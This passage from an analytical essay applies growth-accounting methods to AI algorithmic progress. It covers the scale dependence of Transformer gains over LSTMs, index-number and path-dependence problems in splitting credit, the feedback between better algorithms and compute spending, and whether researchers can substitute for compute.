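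They also write that the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that C = A·T is misspecified. That is fair for the range the experiments covered, where the gap between LSTMs and Transformers clearly widened. But it doesn't make min(A, T) the right replacement, because the Transformer was better at every size, including the smallest, and its advantage grew gradually. The true relationship lies somewhere between the two formulas.

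### Why the historical record cannot settle it

Economists would call scale-dependent progress a kind of biased technical change. The Transformer, for example, raised the return to further compute instead of helping equally at every scale. Bias is hard to measure because it is hard to distinguish from the ease with which one input can replace another.

This difficulty remains even with a complete record of one economy's output, inputs and prices. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved that a different production function, with any chosen degree of substitution or any chosen bias, could have generated the same record.

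In any one year, quantities show one point on the production function, and prices show its slope at that point if markets are competitive. Neither shows how the slope would have changed if firms had used a different mix of inputs that year. By the next year the mix has changed, but the function may have changed too, so comparing the two years doesn't isolate the effect of the mix.

An example makes this concrete. Suppose that in one year capital per hour of work grows by 2 percent, capital's income falls by 1 percent relative to labour's, and the residual is 1.1 percent, with a capital share of 0.3. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise capital per hour when capital becomes one percent cheaper relative to labour. In Y = F(aK, bL), where a and b are the separate improvements to capital and labour, a constant σ implies

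growth of (capital income ÷ labour income) = ((σ − 1) ÷ σ) × (growth of K/L + growth of a − growth of b)

The residual must also equal 0.3 times the growth of a plus 0.7 times the growth of b. These two equations have three unknowns, so each value of σ gives different growth rates for a and b.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Improvement in capital, a | Improvement in labour, b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
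| 0.67 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.8 | 2.5% | 0.5% |

Every row reproduces the year's figures, but progress mostly helped workers in the first, was neutral in the second, and mostly improved machines in the third. More years of data add equations, but they add unknowns just as fast unless the economist assumes that the rates of progress follow some pattern.

Economists have tried that. McAdam, Willman and Leon-Ledesma, in *Identifying the elasticity of substitution with biased technical change*, used simulated data with known true values to show that the estimation can succeed if the production function is estimated together with the equations for what firms pay each input, with all variables expressed relative to a common base point. Stewart and Li, in *Are factor biases and substitution identifiable?*, applied this method to unusually consistent Canadian data for 1961 to 2012, letting the rate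 of each kind of progress vary smoothly over time. Several quite different sets of values fitted almost equally well, and they concluded that the theorem was "manifested in our findings, not overcome by them". Earlier studies of the United States and the euro area had given clearer answers, so the method may work for some economies, but it isn't reliable.

The AI record has the same weakness. If A had equalled T every year, both formulas in the appendix would give C = T² for every model ever trained, and no statistical method could tell them apart from that record. Real compute and algorithms have not risen at exactly the same rate, but they are so strongly correlated that the data provide little evidence for choosing between the formulas.

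AI researchers can create the missing observations by training models with old and new recipes across the same range of sizes. The scaling experiments did this, so the theorem no longer applies within the range they tested. Beyond that range, the conclusion again depends on an assumption that the fitted curves continue.

### New capital and more capital

Embodied technical change and scale-dependent progress both make technology depend on capital. A factory can get the whole benefit of an improvement embodied in machines by replacing its old machines without expanding, whereas a scale-dependent algorithm requires more capital, whether old or new.

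Suppose a lab can afford only small training runs, in which the Transformer is 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. If the lab switches entirely to the latest chips but performs the same number of operations, the Transformer's advantage stays at 7.9-fold. If it keeps its old chips and runs them nearly 30 times as long, the advantage rises to 29-fold.

Counting FLOP instead of chips takes faster hardware out of the residual, but no way of counting FLOP removes the effect of scale, because that gain comes from the total amount of FLOP and not from the quality of each unit. In this respect the effect resembles economies of scale, which Denison listed separately from the growth of knowledge. But ordinary economies of scale exist even when methods stay the same, whereas here a change of method makes scale more valuable.

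Some methods need memory and fast connections between chips as well as FLOP. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token, so it can have a very large number of parameters without performing many more operations. Sanderson and colleagues point out that a lab still has to store all the parameters and move data quickly between chips. A count of operations doesn't capture this requirement, and a lab with plenty of FLOP but little memory or slow connections would gain less from the method.

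### How far the evidence reaches

In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho accepts that scale dependence helps explain fast measured progress but calls the extrapolation heroic. The experiments in the version he read used 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP (under 10^17 for the LSTMs), while the conclusions went up to 10^23, five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. The current reconstruction stops at 2023 compute, which is about 10^22 FLOP judging by the 3.7-fold gain from the change of scaling rule, so it still extrapolates by four or five orders of magnitude.

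Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the total is to the difference between the two exponents by changing it by 25 percent either way, while keeping the LSTM's curve fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where they had measurements. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A shift of less than 0.007 in one exponent can therefore make the reconstruction explain either a small part of the 22,000-fold gain or more than all of it. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total in every case, so that finding is much more secure than the 3,360-fold total.

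The exponents may be off by more than this. Other researchers have found exponents for Transformers of between 0.092 and 0.154, depending on the text and how they split it into tokens. The LSTM's exponent would probably vary too, but nobody knows by how much. The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and they note that the field took many years to find the best settings for large Transformers. A similar effort on LSTMs might narrow the gap. Gundlach's team did look for improvements, though, and removing a standard technique against overfitting lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

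Gundlach and colleagues' largest constant gain, no more than 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, is also open to question. They based it on earlier comparisons. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from a group that researches the transition to advanced AI, cites two later studies that found gains of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20. In both studies the gain keeps growing with compute, and Sanderson and colleagues had already classed the method as dependent on compute. The two figures can't lie on the same curve, since the larger gain is at the smaller scale. But if 7-fold is right at the 2023 frontier, using it in place of 2-fold would raise the reconstruction from 3,360-fold to about 11,800-fold, and almost all of the gain would then depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues reply that the better recipes for these models fall outside the years they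 studied.

The experiments also leave out techniques that let models read long passages. Because of this omission, Byrnes doubted that the paper could account for nearly all of the measured gain, as its first version seemed to. Those techniques probably contributed something, but the experiments could not detect it because their models read only 128 tokens at a time. One of the paper's authors answered that the study covers only innovations up to the middle of 2023. Byrnes's objection is less pressing for the current version, which leaves more of the gain unexplained, because the missing techniques could account for some of the remainder.

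Gains from better data may change with scale differently from gains in model design. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but they cite a study in which one carefully filtered collection of text was 10 times as efficient as older ones, while most collections were within a factor of three of each other. They also note that better text might steepen the curve instead of just shifting it. Forethought cites a paper that found the opposite for filtering, where the gains shrink as compute grows until it is best not to filter at all. If so, some progress favours small runs, and the small-model experiment that replaced 2019 text with 2025 text probably overstated the value of better text at the frontier.

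Post-training is even more uncertain. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds at the task, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Forethought therefore thinks the method probably works poorly below a certain scale and better above it, but concedes that nobody has published a curve relating its gain to compute. A suitable experiment would be hard to design because reinforcement learning follows several other training stages that all affect the result.

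Ho raises a different problem. Progress that depends on scaling up should slow when scaling slows, yet by early 2026 models had improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data explain this more easily. The observation counts against scale dependence as a complete explanation, but less than it appears to, because labs were spending more on post-training, which most compute figures omit. Ho's estimate of 10-fold a year is far above the reconstruction's 2-fold, but it includes post-training and better data.

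Cunningham and colleagues accept the experiments but question what they imply about the future. Labs may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If so, they might find methods that suit small runs if compute stopped growing.

### What scale dependence means for limits on compute

This question matters for policy because several proposals for slowing AI development rely on limiting the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would cap them at 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. At that rate, after five years a run at the cap could produce a model as capable as one that needed 243 times as much compute at the start. The drafters therefore propose restricting research on algorithms too, which they acknowledge is controversial.

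If much of that 3-fold rate came from growth in compute, a cap would stay effective for longer. Forethought used the first version of the reconstruction to compare two histories from 2017 to 2025. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. At the slower rate, efficiency gains would weaken the cap by a factor of about 25 in five years instead of 243. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer, so efficiency would rise much less in a period without such a switch.

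These figures don't transfer directly to a cap a million times higher. Forethought itself warns that past rates become a poorer guide if more or fewer methods work at 10^27 FLOP than worked at 10^18. Small models can also gain from better algorithms. Sanderson and colleagues trained some with improvements that they expected to work at any scale, and found a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. They argue from this that restricting access to chips would slow progress without stopping it. One of their improvements, FlashAttention, makes training faster without reducing the number of operations, so it would not count as algorithmic progress if measured in FLOP.

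The opposite policy, which lets compute grow while holding algorithms back, looks harder to carry out. Forethought's example is *AI 2040*, a plan under which the largest training runs would grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while algorithmic progress slowed. Larger runs make scale-dependent methods easier to spot because their advantage over the alternatives grows. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version might beat an LSTM 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a good one, and researchers would almost certainly notice.

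## Does the split depend on the baseline and the order of comparison?

When the gain from an algorithm depends on scale, anyone who reports a single figure has to choose the scale at which to measure it. Economists face a similar choice when they add up outputs or inputs, because the prices they use as weights change over time. They call this the index-number problem. It is why Abramovitz's figure for the growth of US input per head depended so much on which decade's prices he used.

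### Old prices and new prices

Suppose a country makes only bread and computers.

| Year | Loaves | Price of a loaf | Computers | Price of a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $1 | 10 | $10 |
| 2 | 105 | $1 | 20 | $5 |
| 3 | 110 | $1 | 40 | $2.50 |

At year 1 prices (a base-period measure), output rises from $200 to $510, or 2.55-fold. At year 3 prices (an end-period measure), it rises from $125 to $210, or 1.68-fold. Both calculations are correct. They differ because computers became cheaper as they became more plentiful, so the growth in computers counts for more at the old prices. The geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product) is 2.07.

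A chained measure calculates growth one year at a time, updating the prices for each yearly step, and multiplies the results. Prices from the start of each step give 1.53 × 1.51, or 2.31-fold growth, while prices from the end of each step give 1.85-fold. These figures are closer together than 2.55 and 1.68, and shorter steps would bring them closer still.

Growth accountants also use chained measures. The usual formula is the Törnqvist index, which weights each input's growth between two neighbouring years by the average of its income shares in those years. Hulten explains that economists had no particular reason to prefer this formula until Erwin Diewert showed in 1976 that it is exact for the translog production function, a flexible form that closely approximates many others.

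### When the path matters

A chained index can also depend on what happened between the first year and the last. In 1973 Hulten worked out when it does not. A chained index adds up many small changes, as a hiker might add up every rise and fall on a walk. The hiker's total depends only on where the walk starts and ends, because each point on the hill has a single height. Likewise, a chained productivity index depends only on its endpoints if some function has slopes equal to the index's weights at every point. In growth accounting that function is the production function, and the index depends only on its endpoints if returns to scale are constant, markets pay inputs what they contribute and technical change is neutral.

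Biased technical change generally breaks the condition for path independence. Hulten notes that path dependence is then a property of production itself. An economist who knows the form of the bias can sometimes correct for it. Otherwise, they have to estimate the production function or accept that the index may not be unique.

*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) describes an extreme case for real GDP. A country produces only food, and its output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by only 1 percent a year. As food becomes abundant, people spend a growing share of their income on music, so real GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. If the quartets then disappeared, the country would have as much food as if they had never existed, but its real GDP would be lower. This difference cannot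 arise if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions at every income, but in reality richer people spend a smaller share on food.

### The Transformer at two scales

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at small scale, and extrapolates a ratio of 77 at 2017 compute. The smaller figure measures the gain from the new method at the old scale, like a base-period measure, and the larger one measures it at the new scale. Their geometric mean is about 25.

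Suppose the large runs used 1,000 times as much compute as the small ones. To match the large Transformer, an LSTM would then need 77,000 times as much compute as the small LSTM used (1,000 × 77). A lab could scale up compute first or switch to the Transformer first.

| Order | Factor for algorithms | Factor for compute | Algorithms' share of log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the Transformer, then scale up | 7.9 | 9,750 | 18% |
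| Scale up, then switch | 77 | 1,000 | 39% |
| Geometric mean of the two | 25 | 3,120 | 28% |

In the first row, compute contributes more than 1,000-fold because each extra operation is worth more to a Transformer than to an LSTM. Both orders start and end with the same models, so data on those models cannot show which split is right. Labs mostly scaled up LSTMs before switching to Transformers, so a chained measure, which follows the path they took, would give a result near the second row. If researchers had invented the Transformer five years earlier, the same measure would have attributed less to algorithms and more to compute, even if the models of 2017 had been identical.

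The order of changes can affect the split even when a lab returns to its starting point. Suppose it scales up its LSTMs, switches to Transformers for a 77-fold gain, shrinks its runs to their original size, and then switches back to LSTMs for a 7.9-fold loss. The lab ends with the same algorithm and compute it began with, but a chained index would show that algorithms had become 9.7 times better (77 ÷ 7.9) and that the contribution of compute had fallen by the same factor.

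The geometric mean treats the two orders equally. Shapley averaging, a method from game theory, extends this to any number of inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every possible order. Both are reasonable conventions for sharing credit.

Even at a named scale, the size of the gain depends on which method is trained at that scale. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a Transformer trained with 10^18 FLOP performs as well as an LSTM trained with about 90 times as much compute. But an LSTM trained with 10^18 FLOP performs as well as a Transformer trained with about 26 times less. Either figure could be called the Transformer's gain at 10^18 FLOP. The second is smaller because it compares the designs at a lower level of performance, where the gap between them is narrower. Gundlach and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by defining the gain in terms of the older method's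 compute, but a reader comparing studies would have to check which definition each one uses.

### The choice of reference algorithm

Measuring every new model against one fixed algorithm raises the same problem. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in size and are trained with more compute each year, in line with the historical trend. Their algorithmic efficiency improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM. But it is always 2-fold when measured against a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, so it doesn't improve from year to year.

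The 63 percent is somewhat lower than the 75 percent a year that the fitted exponents implied, but both are far from zero. Using a fixed LSTM reference resembles valuing every year's output at first-year prices, while updating the reference each year resembles chaining. The LSTM is the right reference for estimating how far a lab that still used LSTMs would have fallen behind, and last year's best method is the right one for estimating how much this year's research has added. For forecasting, the recent reference is usually better, since no leading lab will go back to LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues warn that even if we knew for certain that progress against a fixed algorithm was exponential, that would not guarantee any progress relative to current models.

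The scale of the run also determines whether algorithms have improved faster than hardware. Moore's law amounts to about a 32-fold gain over ten years. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, algorithms improved about 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP, less than hardware, but 3,360-fold for runs at 2023 compute levels.

In computer science, the gain from a better algorithm often depends on the size of the problem. A simple way of sorting a list takes on the order of n² steps for n items, while a better one takes about n × log n. Ignoring constant factors, the better method is about 100 times as fast for a thousand items and 50,000 times as fast for a million. Ho and colleagues cite a survey in which 30 to 43 percent of algorithms had improved faster than hardware for problems of about a million items, and the share would be different for another size.

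### Dividing credit among complementary inputs

Nelson (1973), in *Recent Exercises in Growth Accounting*, took the objection further and argued that there is no unique way to divide growth among complementary inputs. He returned to the point in a 1981 essay. *Technology and Growth*, a 1997 review in Issues in Science and Technology, summarises his reasoning. New equipment carries new technology into use, and educated workers help firms learn to use it. Growth in one input therefore raises the contribution of the others, so dividing up the credit makes little sense.

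Suppose output is capital multiplied by technology, and both start at 1. If both double, output rises from 1 to 4. Doubling capital alone would have added 1, and so would doubling technology alone. The remaining 1 of the increase appears only when both double, so it can't be attributed to either input alone.

Taking logarithms hides the dependence on order in this case, because output is the product of the two inputs, so each gets exactly half the credit. In the Transformer example, the log shares still depended on the order.

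Ablation experiments have the same problem, which probably explains why the product of the separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured was larger than the total gain. They point out that Adam, a newer algorithm for updating parameters, makes Transformers more efficient, while most of the best LSTMs used older alternatives. The gain from Adam therefore depends on the architecture it is used with.

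Growth accountants can still divide small changes between capital and technology. If each grows by 1 percent, output grows by 2.01 percent, and only 0.01 points belong to neither alone. Solow's equation is exact for infinitely small changes, so accountants can apportion each one and add up the results. This works well for a country whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, but less well for AI, where changes within a single year are large. If compute grows 4-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, effective compute rises from 1 to 12. Compute alone would have added 3 and algorithms alone 2, so 6 of the 11 added units require both.

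Breaking the year into small steps would usually remove this leftover, but the total would then depend on the path unless Hulten's condition held. An exception is the extreme formula from Cunningham and colleagues, C = min(A, T)·T. If A and T start equal, half of the gain from raising both together can't be attributed to either input alone, however small the change.

An accountant can also report the interaction as a separate item. *Disentangling neutral, directional, and complementarity effects of technological change* (Feder, 2025) develops a similar growth-accounting method and applies it to 32 OECD countries from 1994 to 2019. For AI, reporting the interaction separately would at least show how much of a split depends on convention.

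### Yearly gains on different tasks

Forecasters often multiply yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency to estimate long-run progress. This is valid only if each year's gain applies to the same work. Suppose new methods cut the compute needed for image recognition 10-fold one year, for translation the next year, and for coding the year after. A researcher who studied a different task each year would find three 10-fold gains and might report 1,000-fold progress. But each task now needs a tenth of its original compute, so the total gain across the three is 10-fold.

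Something similar may happen in language models. If filtering training text helps larger models less, a gain measured several years ago may no longer hold for frontier models. Post-training data that raises scores on one year's benchmarks may do little for the tasks that matter later. If so, multiplying the yearly figures overstates how much better today's methods are than old ones at any particular task.

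The objection doesn't apply to the Transformer or the 2022 rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Both still help in much larger runs, and their advantage has grown. Multiplying published yearly rates assumes that all the other gains have lasted too. To find out how much of them has, researchers would have to compare old and new training recipes directly on the same current task.

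### Two-by-two tests

A two-by-two test runs the old and new methods with both little compute and a lot. Usually only two of the four combinations have already been run, so researchers have to run the others. The order of comparison doesn't matter if the new method's advantage is the same at both scales; otherwise, the difference between the two advantages measures the interaction between method and compute.

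Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran such a test in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true or shows that there is none. The researchers ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, both on a 1999 computer with a Pentium III processor and on a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average share solved.

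| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| New solvers | 46.8% | 95.5% |

Fichte and colleagues compared new solvers on the old computer (46.8 percent) with old solvers on the new one (40.0 percent) and concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. That is a fair comparison of what each could do alone, but it omits the largest effect, which is the gain from combining them. Better solvers alone add 20.5 points and better hardware alone adds 13.7, while the two together add 69.2, so about half of the improvement required both. Algorithms would receive 30 percent of the credit if the solvers changed first and 80 percent if they changed last.

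The individual solvers show why. MapleSat19, which won a major competition in 2019, solved the most problems of any solver on the new computer but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its designers had tuned it for modern hardware. Among the old solvers, siege solved 37 problems on the old computer and 93 on the new one, while Grasp improved only from 73 to 76. The teams' ranking also depends on how their results are summarised. If we count every problem that at least one member of a team solved, the new solvers on the old computer tie with the old solvers on the new one at 124.

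The percentages have no natural unit, so on a suitably stretched scale the step from 40 to 95.5 percent could equal the step from 26.3 to 46.8, and the interaction would disappear. Raw benchmark scores for AI models have the same weakness, but compute-equivalent gains do not. The Transformer's gain rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the range of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, so its interaction with scale does not depend on the extrapolation to 77.

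The newest such test, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, crosses recipes with training text instead of compute. The researchers trained all 49 combinations of seven yearly recipes and seven yearly text collections at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. Adding one effect for the recipe and one for the text explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, and they concluded that the two gains are mostly independent. But in their own compute figures, the joint gain was well below the product of the two separate gains, which fits that conclusion poorly. The 88 percent is an average over the whole grid, so the newest recipe and the newest text could still interact strongly. And because the researchers trained most combinations only once, they can't separate interaction from noise in the remaining 12 percent.

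They also doubt that a test at this scale captures the main benefit of better recipes. In their view, many model improvements mainly made larger runs possible, because older recipes become unstable or run out of memory as models grow. At a scale where the old recipe can't complete a training run, no amount of extra compute would let it match the new one, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined.

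## How far do compute growth and algorithmic progress cause each other?

Growth accounting describes how output and inputs changed over a period. It does not show what would have happened if one input had grown more slowly, because inputs affect one another. A country with better technology can afford more machines, and a lab with better algorithms may decide to buy more chips. The lab then uses some of those chips to look for even better algorithms.

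### Capital growth caused by technology

Suppose a country's TFP grows by g percent a year, capital's share of income is one third, and people save a constant fraction of what they earn. As output grows, investment grows with it, and the capital stock eventually grows at the same rate as output. Call the growth rate of output per worker x. Capital per worker then also grows at x, and Solow's equation gives

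x = g + ⅓x, so x = 1.5g

If TFP grows by 1 percent a year, output per worker grows by 1.5 percent. An accountant would attribute a third of that growth, or 0.5 points, to capital and the other point to TFP. This is correct as a description, since workers have more capital each year and it raises their output. But if TFP had stopped growing, capital per worker would eventually have stopped growing too, and output per worker would have stagnated instead of growing by 0.5 percent a year.

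The economists Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare used a version of the accounts that deals with this by measuring capital relative to output. It starts from the same production function, Y = A·K^(1/3)·L^(2/3). Dividing both sides by Y^(1/3) and rearranging gives

Y/L = A^1.5 × (K/Y)^0.5

In the example, K/Y never changes, so TFP gets credit for all 1.5 points. Capital gets credit only when it grows faster than output, for instance because people start saving a larger share of their income. Both versions fit the same data, so the choice between them depends on whether one wants to know how much the extra machines produced or why the country has them.

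Capital may also raise TFP. Hulten describes the growth models of Paul Romer and Robert Lucas, in which one firm's investment in equipment, research or skills also makes other firms more productive. The residual then equals the productivity growth that would have happened anyway plus a spillover coefficient times the growth of capital. Suppose capital grows by 4 percent a year and each percent raises everyone's productivity by 0.1 percent. If the residual is 0.9 percent, investment caused 0.4 percentage points of it, but growth accounting doesn't separate that part from the rest.

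### Better algorithms and spending on compute

Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare's question, applied to AI, is how much of the growth in compute happened because algorithms improved. Matthew Barnett's Epoch AI essay *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argued that better algorithms usually raise spending on compute. It responded to commentators who expected demand for chips to fall after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models.

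Barnett gives two reasons why algorithmic progress can increase spending on compute. Better algorithms produce a better model from a training run of the same size, which makes large runs more profitable. They also make AI services cheaper. If AI can easily replace other things that firms buy, such as labour, firms switch to AI so much that they spend more on it in total despite the lower price. If AI mainly complements those things, firms spend less on it.

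A simple model shows how much compute growth algorithmic progress could cause. Suppose a lab's revenue is proportional to its effective compute raised to the power one third, and the price of compute is constant. The lab buys compute until another dollar of it brings in only a dollar of revenue. It therefore spends a third of its revenue on compute, so compute and revenue grow together, like capital and output in the national example. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the lab buys 1.41 times as much compute, and its effective compute rises 2.83-fold (2^1.5). A researcher would attribute a third of the log growth in effective compute to compute, although the lab bought the extra compute only because its algorithms improved.

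The model's result reverses if customers want only a fixed level of capability, because doubling efficiency then halves the compute that the lab needs. Barnett takes this possibility seriously because it seems to have happened with ordinary computers. The price of computation fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent of US GDP in 2000, but that share then fell as most people who wanted computers already had them. Barnett expects demand for AI to take longer to saturate because AI could replace human labour, which receives about 60 percent of US income.

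Barnett also points out that spending on AI compute rose more than 1,000-fold while algorithms were improving quickly. This rules out the claim that better algorithms always reduce spending, but it is weak evidence that they increased it, because investors' optimism and better chips could also have caused the rise.

Whether algorithmic progress leads to more compute also depends on the type of improvement. Distillation mostly helps labs copy existing capabilities cheaply, so it gives them little reason to train larger models. DeepSeek's main changes to model design should also help the largest training runs, making them more attractive. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that companies use all their efficiency gains to train smarter models and usually spend more on training as well.

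According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though its projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A study that counted only final training runs would therefore find falling compute and very fast algorithmic progress.

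Total spending has kept rising. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

### Compute used to find better algorithms

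Labs use most of their development compute before the final training run begins. Epoch AI reached this conclusion for OpenAI in 2024 by comparing spending figures from the company's investor documents with estimates of what its released models cost to train. For GPT-4.5, for example, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly rental price. The documents included projections for the last months of the year, and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how it distinguishes "training" from "research" spending.

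Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

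MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and leaving out that model's family lowers it to about 12 percent. The shares would be somewhat higher if Denain and Wu had counted operations instead of dollars, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Still, final runs are a minority of spending at all three companies.

The rest of the money pays for experiments at different scales, synthetic data, and models that the company never releases. Some of what studies call algorithmic progress therefore comes from compute that they don't count. The amount depends on how strongly research responds to compute. Because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one percent more research effort eventually yields about one percent more algorithmic efficiency.

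Suppose experimental compute makes up two thirds of research effort and triples every year, and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year while efficiency triples. Experimental compute then accounts for two thirds of the growth in efficiency. The table compares three ways to divide the growth in effective compute. Its second row uses the model in which a lab spends a third of its revenue on compute.

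| Method | Compute's share | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth accounting | 58% | 42% |
| Algorithms get credit for the compute that they led labs to buy | 37% | 63% |
| Compute gets credit for the algorithms that experiments produced | 86% | 14% |

The two adjustments move the split in opposite directions, and both effects could apply at once. All three rows use the same data, but the exact percentages depend on assumptions that nobody has measured well.

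### How much compute a new algorithm needs

Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates the compute used to develop individual inventions. It covers 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and recorded how much hardware the researchers had used.

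The experiments for the original Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a full model. Some still required a lot of hardware. For example, developing ZeRO, which divides a large model among many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

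Among the other innovations, the number of operations used grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.9-fold to 3.4-fold. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the trend. Even if regulators had capped compute at the amount used for GPT-2, or at eight H100 chips, about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible. Researchers could also have used less compute to stay under the cap.

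These small amounts seem inconsistent with labs spending most of their development compute before the final run, partly because Peter Barnett counted only published experiments for ideas that succeeded. He left out failures, unpublished trials, the earlier work each idea built on, and most later tests at larger scale. His figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, though not on the compute they needed.

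Tests at larger scale matter most for methods that don't help small models. Josephson, who worked with Sanderson and colleagues on their study of such methods, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs to relate tokens to one another. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was rarely a problem, so its value became clear only as models grew. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain, most of it from the Transformer and its variants. This is a rough judgement from a literature review, and the team's own experiments used only small models.

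A reply on the forum LessWrong to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* argues that careful small experiments could in principle predict large gains at scale, even for a method that does nothing for small models. For example, researchers might measure how the benefit changes across several small model sizes and extrapolate. The reply concedes that the methods labs now keep secret may be much less predictable. Extrapolation saves compute, but the uncertainty about the Transformer's advantage shows how much a small error in the extrapolated slope can matter.

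### Can researchers replace compute?

If a lab could make up for missing compute by hiring more people or running more AI researchers, a shortage of chips would do little to slow algorithmic progress. How well it could do so depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. Suppose the two matter equally at first, and a lab increases its researchers tenfold without adding compute. With an elasticity of 2, research effort rises 4.3-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises 1.8-fold, and it could never double, however many researchers the lab added.

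Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years. If labs responded by using far more compute per employee, the two should be good substitutes. Using 27 yearly observations, Whitfill and Wu related compute per employee to the ratio of wages to compute prices and estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

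That calculation treats a unit of research compute as equally useful whatever the size of the models the lab is developing. Whitfill and Wu then tried assuming that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, so research compute counts only relative to training compute. In this version, the elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

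The answer therefore depends on which version is used, and the data provide little evidence about which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the ratio of research to training compute, which the second version uses to count large experiments, constant. Once the regression controls for training compute, its estimate depends only on how the number of employees moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this version "could be badly wrong".

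The first version is also uncertain. The paper describes its results as similar under every check, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the estimated elasticity of substitution from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute weak complements. Peter Barnett's data offer some evidence against the most extreme form of the second version, because the operations behind published innovations grew more slowly than the compute in leading training runs.

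Other work has not settled the question. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that researchers can probably replace compute more easily in AI than estimates from other industries suggest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI could replace human researchers but leaves experimental compute for future work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could randomly vary teams' staff and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

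### Directed technical change

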